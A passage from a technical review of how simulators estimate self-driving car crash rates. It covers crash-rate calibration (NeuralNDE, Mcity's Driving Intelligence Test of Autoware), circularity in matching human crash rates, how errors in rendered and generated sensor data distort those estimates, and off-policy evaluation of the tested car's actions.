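The prediction rests on about four crashes in 1.3 million miles, a count calculated from the reported test statistic using the paper's formula. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 8 crashes per million miles, so the result shows that the simulated rate has about the right order of magnitude, but not that it is correct to within a factor of two.

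The real rate of 2 per million is also a doubtful target because it comes from American national statistics, while the simulated roads are German motorways. Motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the right target may be well below 2.

The factor of 71,000 probably overstates how heavy the tails are. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution can have more than 4% of its probability beyond five of its own standard deviations. But the power law that Chen and colleagues fitted to one dataset, of cars using adaptive cruise control, puts about 21% of moments beyond five of the standard deviations the network predicted. For that dataset, the predicted standard deviations must be less than half of the true ones. Some of the apparent excess of large deviations therefore comes from errors in the network's predictions, and a normal distribution with the right standard deviation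 would have fit better than the one in the comparison.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the deviations do not depend on the situation, because the network already accounts for it. In their model, a driver two metres from the next bumper is therefore as likely to deviate by ten standard deviations as a driver on an empty road. The distribution is also symmetric, so hard acceleration is as likely as equally hard braking. Real cars can brake much harder than they can accelerate, and drivers have far more reason to brake hard.

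A simulator can also get the timing of drivers' errors wrong. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds fails to react at ten consecutive steps. The simulator draws the deviation at each step independently, so errors at neighbouring steps tend to cancel. Simulated crashes then come mainly from sudden jolts, which a self-driving car may handle better or worse than a driver who slowly drifts towards it. The simulator could therefore have the right crash rate and still test the car on the wrong kinds of danger.

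### NeuralNDE: filtering crashes to match police records

The alternative is to use real crash records to set the simulated crash rate. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) does this for a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the traffic, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 supplied the crash data. The paper's simulator, NeuralNDE, has three parts.

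The behaviour network is a transformer that takes in the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement and predicts the next two. It outputs a normal distribution for each future position, and the simulator draws from these distributions every 0.4 seconds. During training, a second network learns to tell simulated paths from recorded ones, and the behaviour network learns to produce paths that the second network cannot tell from recorded ones. This reduces the drift into unfamiliar states.

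The behaviour network alone produces far too many crashes, so the second part, the conflict critic, checks each set of new positions before the cars move. If two cars would overlap, the critic identifies the type of crash and allows it with a certain probability. If the critic does not allow the crash, the third part, the safety mapping network, changes the movements to prevent it. This network imitates a simple physical rule in which a repelling force acts on the two cars along their directions of travel.

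Yan and colleagues set the acceptance probability in two steps. They start with one value $p$ for all crashes, run the simulator, and compare its crash rate $c_{\text{sim}}$ with the real rate $c_{\text{real}}$. They then update the value and repeat until the rates agree:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}}\,\frac{c_{\text{real}}}{c_{\text{sim}}}$$

Next they give each crash type $j$ its own acceptance probability:

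$$p_j = p\,\frac{\text{real share of type } j}{\text{simulated share of type } j}$$

For example, suppose $p$ is 1 in 1,000, and rear-end collisions make up 20% of simulated crashes but 40% of real ones. The critic then accepts 2 in 1,000 rear-end collisions and 0.75 in 1,000 other crashes, which make up 80% of simulated crashes and 60% of real ones. The total crash rate stays the same.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. It also came close to the real mix of crash types. Both results were to be expected given the calibration, so they show that the procedure works but are not independent evidence that the simulated crashes happen for the right reasons. Yan and colleagues also compared three simulated crashes with videos of real ones: a driver who failed to yield, one who strayed into the next lane, and one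 who hit a waiting car from behind. The simulated crashes resembled the real ones, which shows that the simulator can produce realistic crashes, but three examples cannot establish what share of its crashes are realistic.

The filtering, like a penalty for collisions, makes realistic and unrealistic crashes of the same type rarer by the same factor, so it does not make the remaining crashes more realistic.

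The safety mapping network also affects how simulated cars avoid crashes. Yan and colleagues report that it reduces the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. If the factor is 1,000, the network prevents a crash about every five miles, acting in the last 0.4 seconds before impact. Real drivers who avoid a crash usually start reacting earlier.

The main difficulty in testing a self-driving car this way is that the acceptance probabilities come from crashes between human drivers. If the tested car pulls out when no human would, human crash records cannot show how often the other driver would fail to avoid it. If the safety mapping network also acts on conflicts with the tested car, it may prevent crashes that the car's own mistakes would have caused.

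### Simulating the errors that cause crashes

Several of the same researchers have since changed their approach. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make simulated drivers commit errors and let crashes follow, instead of deciding which crashes to accept. They start from research on crash causes, which attributes about 41% of crashes to failures to notice something, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution, and 7% to sleep-related factors.

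At each time step, every simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a certain time. A driver who ignores the car alongside may change lanes into it, and one who ignores a car in a roundabout may pull out in front of it. Whether they crash depends on what everyone else does, including the tested car. This is clearly better than filtering, because the tested car gets a chance to avoid a crash when another driver makes a mistake.

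Calibration then means adjusting how often each error occurs. Let $R_k$ be the real frequency of crash type $k$, and let $A_{k,i}$ be the contribution of error $i$ to that type. The unknowns are the factors $I_i$ by which to multiply the probability of each error. Liu and colleagues choose them to solve

$$\min_{I}\ \sum_k\Big|\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i - R_k\Big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.5 < I_i < 2$$

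With one extra variable for each absolute difference, this becomes a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

Suppose that in simulation, ignoring the car ahead causes 1 rear-end crash per million miles. Ignoring the car alongside causes 0.5 sideswipes and, when someone swerves in too closely, 0.2 rear-end crashes. The real rates are 0.75 sideswipes and 0.9 rear-end crashes. To match the real sideswipe rate, the second error must become 1.5 times as common, which raises the rear-end crashes it causes to 0.3. The first error must then cause the remaining 0.6, so it must become 0.6 times as common.

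The calculation assumes that twice as many errors cause twice as many crashes. This fails when a crash requires two drivers to make a mistake at once, because doubling both error rates makes those crashes four times as common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only for small changes, so they limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation, and adjust again.

Making a simulated driver ignore a nearby car is a good way to model failing to notice something, the most common cause of crashes, but it is less suitable for modelling bad decisions. A driver who misjudges a gap has seen the other car and will usually brake on realising the mistake, whereas a simulated driver who ignores a car does not react to it until the lapse ends. That lapse would probably be harder for the tested car to handle than a misjudged gap.

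### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied this method to a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Its roads include an urban main street, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The calibrated simulated human traffic crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real traffic. The mix of crash types and the kinds of road where crashes happened were also close to those in Ann Arbor's records.

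The close agreement between the simulated and real crash rates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two rates cover different roads and conditions. The real rate is a statewide average from five years of Michigan crash records, which include motorways, country roads, night driving and snow. The simulation covers town streets by day in good weather. The Ann Arbor roundabout in the NeuralNDE study has about 195 crashes per million miles, 65 times the state average. That roundabout is unusually dangerous, but a small network full of junctions, like Mcity's, should still have many more crashes per mile than the state as a whole. If so, simulated traffic that matches the state average crashes too rarely for Mcity's roads.

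Liu and colleagues also report simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times at lights, but they had no real data to compare them with.

They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. In their Driving Intelligence Test, the system drove about 3,500 laps among simulated drivers, and importance sampling made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The system received the true positions of all other vehicles, so none of these crashes came from failing to detect one.

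Some of the faults were easy to confirm. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also braked too late for drivers who ignored its right of way, and stopped in the middle of a junction for cross traffic that was facing a red light. The manual already listed this last problem as a limitation.

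Errors in the traffic model are unlikely to change the conclusion that Autoware crashes far more often than human drivers. In a separate set of planned encounters, where the results did not depend on how often each situation occurs, Autoware failed 8 of 14 basic skills. It collided in 46% of cases in which another vehicle merged into a roundabout. Even if the simulated drivers made mistakes ten times too often, and this made Autoware's estimated crash rate ten times too high, the corrected rate would still be 100 times that of a human driver. Testing a car with a crash rate close to that of human drivers would require a far more accurate traffic model.

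Liu and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware around the Mcity track among virtual vehicles from the same traffic model. They report crashes consistent with the simulation but give no crash rate. A physical test like this can reveal errors in how the simulated car moves, but not in how the simulated drivers behave, because the track test and the simulation use the same traffic model.

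### Whether matching the human crash rate is circular

If a developer tunes a simulator until its human drivers crash at the real rate, the match comes from the tuning and is not evidence that the simulator can predict the crash rate of a different driver. Chen and colleagues make a version of this criticism of NeuralNDE, whose predicted crash rate was wrong by several orders of magnitude before filtering.

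Even a simulator that matches the human crash rate can misestimate a self-driving car's crash rate, because many combinations of causes produce the same human rate. Suppose crashes have only two causes, a driver's own inattention and sudden cut-ins by others. In one simulator, inattention causes 1.8 crashes per million miles and cut-ins cause 0.2. In another, the figures are reversed. Human drivers crash twice per million miles in both. If a self-driving car is never inattentive and avoids half of the cut-in crashes that a human driver would have, it crashes 0.1 times per million miles in the first simulator and 0.9 times in the second.

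In general, let $e_i$ be how often danger $i$ occurs per mile. Let $h_i$ be the probability that it leads to a crash for a human driver, and $a_i$ the same probability for the tested car. The human crash rate is the sum of all $e_i h_i$, and the car's is the sum of all $e_i a_i$. If human drivers sometimes crash in each danger, dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{r_{\text{car}}}{r_{\text{human}}} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{a_i}{h_i}$$

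where $w_i$ is the share of human crashes that danger $i$ causes. Matching the total human crash rate fixes $r_{\text{human}}$ but none of the shares. If the tested car is twice as good as a human at everything, the shares don't matter. But self-driving cars have different strengths and weaknesses from people, so the ratios $a_i/h_i$ vary widely and the estimate depends on the shares.

If people never crash in a certain situation, its $h_i$ is zero and it adds nothing to the human crash rate. Crash records then cannot show whether the simulator produces that situation often enough, even if the tested car regularly fails in it. Autoware's trouble with cross traffic approaching a red light may be an example. Only recordings of ordinary driving can show how often these situations occur.

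Matching the number of crashes of each type, as well as the total, narrows down the mix of causes in a simulator but doesn't determine it. A rear-end collision can happen because the driver behind was inattentive or because the driver in front cut in too closely. Police may record both as rear-end collisions, although a self-driving car would avoid far more of the first kind than the second. If a simulator has ten causes of crashes and the records have four crash types, the records leave at least six quantities undetermined.

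One reply is that matching the human crash rate is still worth doing. Human drivers are the only drivers whose crash rates are well known in most places, and a simulator in which they crash 100 times too often can't give a usable estimate of absolute risk for any driver. Calibrating the simulator to the human rate removes this error. It also limits how wrong each cause's share of crashes can be, since no single cause can produce more crashes than the real total.

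Liu and colleagues can give a stronger reply because they model the causes of crashes. Studies of crash causes estimate something close to the shares $w_i$, so a simulator that reproduces them is less likely to produce the right crash rate for the wrong reasons. The strength of this reply depends on the quality of those studies, and on whether ignoring a neighbour is a fair substitute for the different mistakes that people make.

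### Checks that the calibration did not use

The best answer to the circularity objection is to compare the simulator with data that weren't used to tune it. For NeuralNDE, these data include crash severity, which Yan and colleagues estimated from how abruptly each car's speed changed on impact. The calibration equations contain only the crash rate and the crash types, yet the simulated severities resembled those in the police reports. This supports the simulator, but not very strongly, because cars in a roundabout are slow and most crashes there would be minor whatever caused them.

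Yan and colleagues also checked near misses. They measured the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart, and the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. Both distributions were close to those in real traffic, which is some evidence that last-moment rescues don't distort the simulation. However, cars are often less than 10 metres apart in a busy roundabout, so a modest number of unnatural escapes could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary encounters. The behaviour network also learned from recordings of the same roundabout, so this check is less independent than the one on severity.

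*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on crash prediction, concludes that near misses are useful for ranking dangers but not for calculating crash rates. Many encounters in which two vehicles are less than 1.5 seconds from colliding end safely, and the relationship between such encounters and crashes varies with the place and with how a near miss is defined.

Near misses can still help to choose between simulators that have the same crash rate. In the example with two causes, the second simulator has nine times as many cut-in crashes as the first. Unless its cut-ins are much more violent, it should also have many more near misses from cut-ins, and a few thousand hours of recorded traffic could show which simulator is closer to reality. The comparison has to count near misses per mile for each cause, rather than compare only the overall shape of a distribution.

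For Mcity, simulated and real crashes happened on similar kinds of road. This may be an independent check, since the published linear programme contains only crash types. The check would be more convincing if the simulated and real crashes came from the same roads.

Crash records are another source of error. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor crashes. If nearly all crashes are minor, a reported rate of 3 per million miles means a true rate of 4.3 to 5. NeuralNDE counts any contact between two vehicles as a crash, so a perfect simulator using that definition should produce more crashes than the police records show. Calibrating it to those records makes its traffic too safe. Comparing only crashes with injuries would reduce this error but leave fewer crashes to compare.

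Li and colleagues also warn that a simulator can match overall statistics and still miss fatal crashes. In their example, a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility occur together too rarely in simulators that vary each condition independently.

A more demanding test, which none of these studies reports, would calibrate a simulator under one set of conditions and predict crashes under another. Yan and colleagues suggest using NeuralNDE to estimate how safe a junction is at different traffic volumes. One could set the acceptance probabilities using crashes from quiet hours, simulate the rush hour with them, and compare the result with police reports of rush-hour crashes. If the simulated crashes have realistic causes, their rate should rise with traffic as the real rate does.

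## How simulated sensor data distort the estimate

Even if simulated traffic behaves exactly like real traffic, the crash estimate is wrong when the tested car detects that traffic better or worse than it would on real roads. The Driving Intelligence Test left out such detection errors. To include them, a simulator has to produce camera images and lidar data, and errors in these data carry over into the estimate.

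### From a changed image to a crash

Driving software often works in stages. A detector turns the sensor data into a list of objects, a forecasting model predicts how they will move, and a planner chooses the car's path. A flaw in a simulated image then affects the estimated crash risk only if it changes the list of objects, the new list leads to a different plan, and the new plan changes the chance of a crash. For example, a blurred pedestrian may affect the estimate, but an oddly shaped cloud usually does not.

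Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. Let $m$ be the probability that the detector finds the pedestrian too late. The car then crashes with probability $c_{\text{late}}$, and otherwise with probability $c_{\text{timely}}$. The risk per encounter is

$$r = m\,c_{\text{late}} + (1-m)\,c_{\text{timely}}$$

Suppose that on real images $m$ is 1 in 1,000, $c_{\text{late}}$ is 20% and $c_{\text{timely}}$ is 1 in 10,000. The risk is then 3 in 10,000. If the simulator blurs pedestrians and $m$ rises to 5 in 1,000, the simulated risk is 11 in 10,000, nearly four times too high. If it instead draws every pedestrian sharp and well lit, and $m$ falls to 1 in 10,000, the simulated risk is 1.2 in 10,000.

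The detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians in time on the real images and 99.5% on the blurred ones. This difference looks negligible as a measure of image quality, but it means five times as many late detections. The real rate of late detections is also hard to measure, because knowing it to within 20% takes 96 late detections, or about 96,000 real encounters of this kind. Even a simulator that gets the average rate right can misjudge the risk. If late detections on real roads happen mostly on rainy nights, when the car also needs longer to stop, a simulator that spreads them evenly over all conditions will make $c_{\text{late}}$ too low.

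### Rebuilding a recorded drive

A reconstruction-based simulator starts from the camera images and lidar data of one drive. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniSim*, store the scene in a neural field, a network that gives the geometry and appearance at any point in space. (A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is the best-known type.) To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera, samples points along it, and adds up their appearance $f_i$:

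$$f = \sum_i w_i f_i,\qquad w_i = \alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the opacity at point $i$. The weight $w_i$ is large at the first solid surface and close to zero for everything behind it. Another network turns the result into the final image. Training adjusts the whole model until the rendered data match the recording. UniSim can then render the scene from positions where the recording car never was. Moving vehicles have their own models, so a tester can move, remove or add them. UniSim fills in the sides of a vehicle that the recording does not show by using what it has learned about other vehicles and assuming that the left and right sides are mirror images.

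For each lidar beam, the program uses the same weights to average the distances of the sampled points. This can put a simulated point in empty space. If a beam grazes a car at 10 metres and the weight is split equally between the car and a wall at 30 metres, the point appears at 20 metres. *NeuRAD* (2024) models the sensors in more detail, including the width of each beam, pulses that never return, and the camera's rolling shutter, which records an image row by row.

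UniSim took about 1.7 hours to learn a scene and then rendered about one full-size image per second. Newer simulators describe the scene with 3D Gaussians, small semi-transparent blobs that graphics chips can draw quickly. *SplatAD* (2024) uses them to render both camera and lidar data in real time. *Instant NuRec* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses a network trained on about 40,000 clips to predict all the Gaussians at once. It reconstructs a scene of 10 to 20 seconds in 1.5 seconds, while NVIDIA's established simulator, NuRec, needs 75 minutes. Its images are slightly worse than NuRec's, and it covers only cameras.

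Reconstruction fails where the recording contains too little information or the model is too simple. Yang and colleagues show that UniSim struggles with objects that come into view only after a lane change, and that it blurs pedestrians because it does not model how their bodies move. Instant NuRec still has trouble with pedestrians because it represents each point's motion as straight lines between three positions, which cannot reproduce a swinging leg. *NeuroNCAP* (2024), a set of simulated crash tests that use neural rendering, lists rain, large departures from the recorded path, and very close objects as further limitations. A renderer can therefore be accurate for most of a drive but fail just before a crash, when the other vehicle is always very close and the tested car may be swerving.

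### Generating a scene that nobody recorded

A generative world model has learned from many other drives what streets look like, so it does not need a recording of the scene from every angle. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. An ordinary simulator tracks where everything is and draws a diagram for each camera, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users. The model takes in these diagrams, one starting image, a text description of the weather and light, and a memory of the frames it has already generated. From these it generates realistic video for one or four cameras, but no lidar data.

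The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, generates both camera and lidar data. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, so it has learned from a very large set of videos as well as from driving. Engineers can control the car's route, the road layout and the other road users, describe a scene in words, or start from an ordinary dashcam video. The announcement shows encounters with a tornado, an elephant and a driver going the wrong way, but the model does not show how often such scenes happen on real roads.

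Generated video can look like real driving even where a reconstruction would fail, which makes its errors harder to notice. Where a reconstruction would show a smear, a generative model fills the gap with something plausible, such as a hedge where there is really a side road. It may also generate typical pedestrians more often than unusual ones, which would make $m$ too low.

The quality of simulated sensor data also falls over long rollouts, as it does for simulated traffic. NVIDIA measures this with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which is lower when a set of generated videos is more similar to a set of real ones. Over 20-second rollouts, FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. A model trained with a shorter memory did worse, with an FVD of 409.2 at the end. Waymo also says that stable quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, but its announcement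 contains no measurements of fidelity.

OmniDreams also changes the timing of the tested car's reactions. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at once, and the car keeps following its planned path until the next batch, 0.53 seconds later. At 50 kilometres per hour, it travels more than seven metres in that time. If a child appears just after a batch begins, the simulated car may brake up to half a second later than a real car that updates its plan ten times per second. This delay could add crashes however good the images are.

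### What image scores measure

The simplest way to check a rendered image is to compare it with a real one taken from the same position. PSNR does this pixel by pixel, and LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from both images. When no real image exists for the new position, researchers usually report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two whole collections of images. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the score depends only on the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of these numbers:

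$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) means that a simulator's images are statistically closer to real ones. FID is a squared distance, so it is very insensitive to rare defects. If one image in 1,000 were missing a pedestrian and the rest were perfect, the score would be only about a millionth of what it would be if every image had that defect. Fréchet video distance (FVD) applies the same idea to video.

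These scores still partly predict what a detector will do. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) found that scenes with better LPIPS and FID also gave more similar detections on real and rendered images. For generative models, image quality may be a poor guide to other properties that a crash estimate depends on. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two driving models and found that the one with better video quality was worse at following the car's commands.

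### Comparing detections on real and rendered images

A more direct test is to run the same detector on a real image and on its rendered copy. Lindström and colleagues did this with 111 daytime scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They held out some frames from each scene, fitted NeuRAD to the rest, rendered the held-out frames, and ran three camera-based detectors on the real and rendered versions. They excluded heavy rain and darkness because no neural renderer at the time could handle water spray and lens flare.

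The table gives each detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that falls with missed objects and false detections. Detection agreement is the average of two scores, one for detections on rendered images, using those on real images as the truth, and one for the reverse. It is high only if the detector makes the same mistakes on both sets of images.

| Detector | mAP, real images | mAP, rendered images | Detection agreement |
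|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer score almost equally well on real images, but on rendered ones PETR loses nearly half of its score and BEVFormer only a quarter. In this simulator, a car with PETR would probably look much more dangerous than the same car with BEVFormer. Rendering errors can therefore also distort a ranking of cars by risk.

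Yang and colleagues found a much smaller gap with UniSim. BEVFormer scored 40.2 on its rendered images and 40.9 on real ones. However, they had fitted UniSim to all frames of each scene, including the ones they used to test the detector. Their test also covered only vehicles, which are easier to reconstruct than pedestrians. Lindström and colleagues' result is probably closer to what a developer would get in a simulation that renders new views. UniSim also reproduced 99.6% of the real lidar points, yet a lidar detector's score fell from 80.8 to 77.0.

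Lindström and colleagues propose making detectors less sensitive to rendering errors instead of improving the images. They trained the detectors further on real images that a program had altered to resemble NeuRAD's output. BEVFormer's agreement rose to 80.7, and its score on real images fell only from 38.4 to 37.5. PETR's score on real images fell much further, from 38.6 to 31.4. A developer who uses this method also has to use the retrained detector on the road, because the estimate doesn't apply to the original.

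Nobody has established how closely detections on simulated and real images must agree for a crash estimate to be reliable. An agreement score of 100 is too strict a target, because even two real photographs taken a few centimetres apart would not produce identical detections. But a score of 99 could still hide the difference in the pedestrian example, since a score calculated over all objects and frames gives very little weight to a few late detections.

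For OmniDreams, NVIDIA ran BEVFormer on the generated video and compared the results with the boxes in the diagrams. The vehicle detection score rose from 0.221 at an intermediate stage of training to 0.400 for the final model. NVIDIA lists no score for the corresponding real frames, so the test doesn't show whether generated vehicles are harder or easier to detect than real ones. The test also doesn't cover pedestrians, although NVIDIA advertises more natural pedestrians as one of the model's strengths.

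### From detections to plans

Similar detections can lead to different plans. Yang and colleagues ran a complete driving system on real images of nine scenes and on UniSim's copies of them, and compared where it planned to be five seconds later. Detection agreement was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the planned positions were on average 6.09 metres apart (assuming metres, since the paper does not state the unit). This corresponds to an average speed difference of about 1.2 metres per second. With images from an older rendering method, the system's forecasts of other vehicles' movements were about 40% less accurate, but its planned positions were only slightly further apart, at 6.15 metres.

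An average difference of six metres could come from small speed differences in every frame, or from a few frames in which the planner brakes on one version and drives on in the other. Only a few of these differences would matter for safety. The planner makes a new plan at every step, so it can correct a bad one before the car has moved far. Because the test followed the recorded drive throughout, it could not show whether the differences shrink or grow once the car acts on its plans.

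NVIDIA's closed-loop tests compared simulators only with each other. Five driving systems ranked in the same order in Instant NuRec as in NuRec, over 140 scenes with six runs each. In 501 other scenes, four systems ranked in the same order in OmniDreams as in NuRec when NVIDIA counted collisions and departures from the road together. Three of those four were the same system with four cameras, two cameras or one, so the order was easy to reproduce.

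NVIDIA regards NuRec as a good stand-in for reality in the OmniDreams comparison because the company counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of the recorded path. Evidence from other reconstruction methods suggests that a four-metre limit is too wide.

### Leaving the recorded path

The table shows how several measures change when researchers move the camera sideways from the recorded path. ReconDreamer is a method that combines reconstruction with generated images. FID values are comparable only within a row, except that the two versions of ReconDreamer can be compared with each other because their values come from the same test.

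| Measure | No shift | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSim, FID (2023) | – | – | 74.7 | 97.5 |
| NeuRAD, FID (2024) | 52.0 | 77.0 | 95.7 | – |
| NeuRAD, BEVFormer's detection agreement | 77.4 | 68.3 | 59.5 | – |
| ReconDreamer++, FID | 13.8 | – | 61.9 | 71.7 |
| ReconDreamer#, FID (2026) | 12.8 | – | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The NeuRAD rows come from Lindström and colleagues, who used the retrained version of BEVFormer. *ReconDreamer#* (2026) improves on its predecessor at every distance, but its FID still quadruples within two metres, much less than a lane's width. Part of the increase is expected, because real photographs taken two metres to the left would also differ from the recorded ones. *WildCity* (2026) reports blurred structures, broken road surfaces and floating debris in images from two older methods at one, three and five metres. If a detector mistakes debris for an obstacle,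 the planner might brake for it, which would add false alarms to the estimate.

Detectors can also fail on perfectly rendered views. When Lindström and colleagues moved the simulated car so that it straddled the edge of the road, a program that maps the road from camera images still placed the car inside the edge. The program's training data contained few such positions, so it might make the same mistake on a real road, in which case the simulator has correctly revealed a fault in the driving software. Distinguishing such a fault from a rendering error would require a real photograph taken from the same position.

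Researchers have found several ways to check simulated images from positions where no real photograph exists. *GA-Drive* (2026) uses scores that measure whether recognisable vehicles and lane lines appear in the right places during a simulated lane change of four metres. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the positions of traffic signs from a detailed map, calculates where each sign should appear after a shift of up to three metres, and counts how many a detector finds. The sign test covers only stationary objects, and if the detector only has to find the sign, a generated sign can pass with the wrong speed limit on it.

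The best evidence comes from real cameras at both the original and the new viewpoint. *MV2* (2026) provides recordings of the same streets from a car, a scooter and a drone. A method called PVG was among the best at reproducing views from the vehicle that supplied its training images, but it did much worse on views from the other vehicles. The paper concludes that simulated images would look unrealistic after even a simple change from the car's lane to the scooter's.

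Generative models' image scores worsen less as the car leaves the recorded path. When NVIDIA sorted closed-loop drives by their distance from that path, NuRec's FVD rose quickly with distance, while OmniDreams' FVD stayed much more stable. But FVD measures how closely video resembles real driving in general, so a plausible hedge generated in front of a side road barely affects the score. NVIDIA also uses a version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images, keeping the recorded geometry and replacing the smears. Such repairs can greatly change how often the tested car collides, as they did in the RECAST experiment.

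Few studies trace an error from the image to the test result. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies, only 61 of which measured more than one of four things: sensor data or detections, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. They add that measuring several of these does not prove that a difference in the images caused a difference in the test result.

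### Replacing images with sampled errors

A developer can also avoid images altogether by using a perception error model. This model takes the simulator's true list of objects and returns a list that the car's sensors and detector might have produced, with some objects missing and others slightly misplaced. *PEM* (2023) defines it as an approximation of sensing and detection combined. Simulation then takes much less computation, because the computer neither renders images nor runs the detector.

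*CoPEM* (2022) gives a typical design. For each object $o$, the program looks up the conditions $c$, such as which zone around the car the object is in. A detection model $d_c$ decides whether the car detects the object at all. If it does, the program draws an error $\varepsilon$ and adds it to the object's true properties:

$$\tilde o = o + \varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon \sim p_c(\varepsilon\mid o)$$

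The zone in front of the car might have few missed objects and small errors, while a distant zone might have more missed objects and larger errors. An early study, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), chose the errors by hand and found that their size changed how the simulated car drove. Errors chosen this way may not match the frequency of errors on real roads.

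A simulator can match a detector's average error rate fairly easily, but crashes depend on how the errors cluster. Suppose a detector running at ten frames per second misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car crashes if it misses the pedestrian for a full second. If the simulator's error model draws each frame independently, the probability of ten misses in a row is 1 in 10 billion. If a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time, as it might be when a lamp post hides part of the pedestrian, the probability is about 4%, even though the average miss rate is the same. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) notes that many perception error models are sequential, meaning that each error depends on earlier ones. Such models can reproduce these clusters if the developer has enough data on long misses.

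Other dependencies are harder to include. Glare can hide a cyclist and the car behind at the same moment, and a detector may miss people in unusual postures. The model can only use conditions that the simulator tracks, and a simulator that represents a person as a box with a position and a size does not track posture. Each new version of the detector makes different errors, so the developer has to refit the model before each release. Some driving software goes directly from images to a plan, so there is no list of objects for the model to alter.

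According to *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022), developers can model perception errors using engineering knowledge, real recordings or simulated data. The paper reports that substitutes for lidar detectors reproduced the car's behaviour with less computation in CARLA, a simulator with hand-built scenes. This shows that a substitute can imitate a detector running on simulated lidar, but if the simulated lidar is wrong, the substitute learns the wrong errors. Real recordings avoid this problem, but someone has to establish where every object actually was, and the recordings will rarely contain an error that occurs once in 100,000 encounters.

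*Attacking Motion Planners* also describes a different approach by Reeb and colleagues, who bound how far the inputs and outputs of each component in the simulation differ from their real distributions. If every bound holds, the simulated system as a whole must behave much like the real one. For rare crashes, this approach has the same problem as a bound on the traffic model, because the total error allowed is tiny and the detector's errors would count toward it.

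## Whether the simulated world responds correctly to the tested car

A simulator can closely match recorded traffic and images and still misjudge whether the tested car crashes. This is because the car will do things that the recorded drivers did not, and the recordings don't show what those actions would have led to.

### Actions that the recordings do not cover

Suppose that in every recorded motorway merge, the merging driver leaves at least 30 metres to the car behind, which keeps a steady speed. Two traffic models learn this equally well. In model A, drivers brake if someone merges less than 10 metres ahead of them, and in model B they never brake for a merging car. Each recorded merge has the same probability under both models, so no score on the recordings can tell them apart.

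Now the tested car merges 8 metres ahead of a car that is going 5 metres per second faster. In model A, the driver behind reacts within a second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and stops gaining on the tested car after closing about 7 of the 8 metres. In model B, the car behind always hits the tested car after 1.6 seconds.

Estimating how one driver would fare from data on another is known as off-policy evaluation. A policy gives the probability of each action $a$ after each history $h$. Let $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ be the policy of the recorded drivers and $\pi_{\text{test}}$ that of the tested car. If the recordings covered everything the tested car does, one could estimate its failure probability without a simulator, by reweighting them:

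$$P_{\text{test}}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{rec}}\!\left[I(x)\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{test}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{rec}}(a_t\mid h_t)}\right]$$

As before, $I(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The other road users' probabilities cancel because they depend only on the history and the action, not on who is driving. But if the tested car does something that no recorded driver would, $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ is zero. Such trajectories never appear in the recordings, so reweighting the recordings cannot account for them, and a simulator has to extrapolate. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

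Even when coverage isn't zero, it can be thin. If people merge this closely once in 100,000 merges and the tested car does so once in 100, a million recorded merges contain about ten examples, each with a weight of 1,000. Small differences in driving style also compound. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 80 steps multiplies to a weight of about 2,000.

### Actions that carry information

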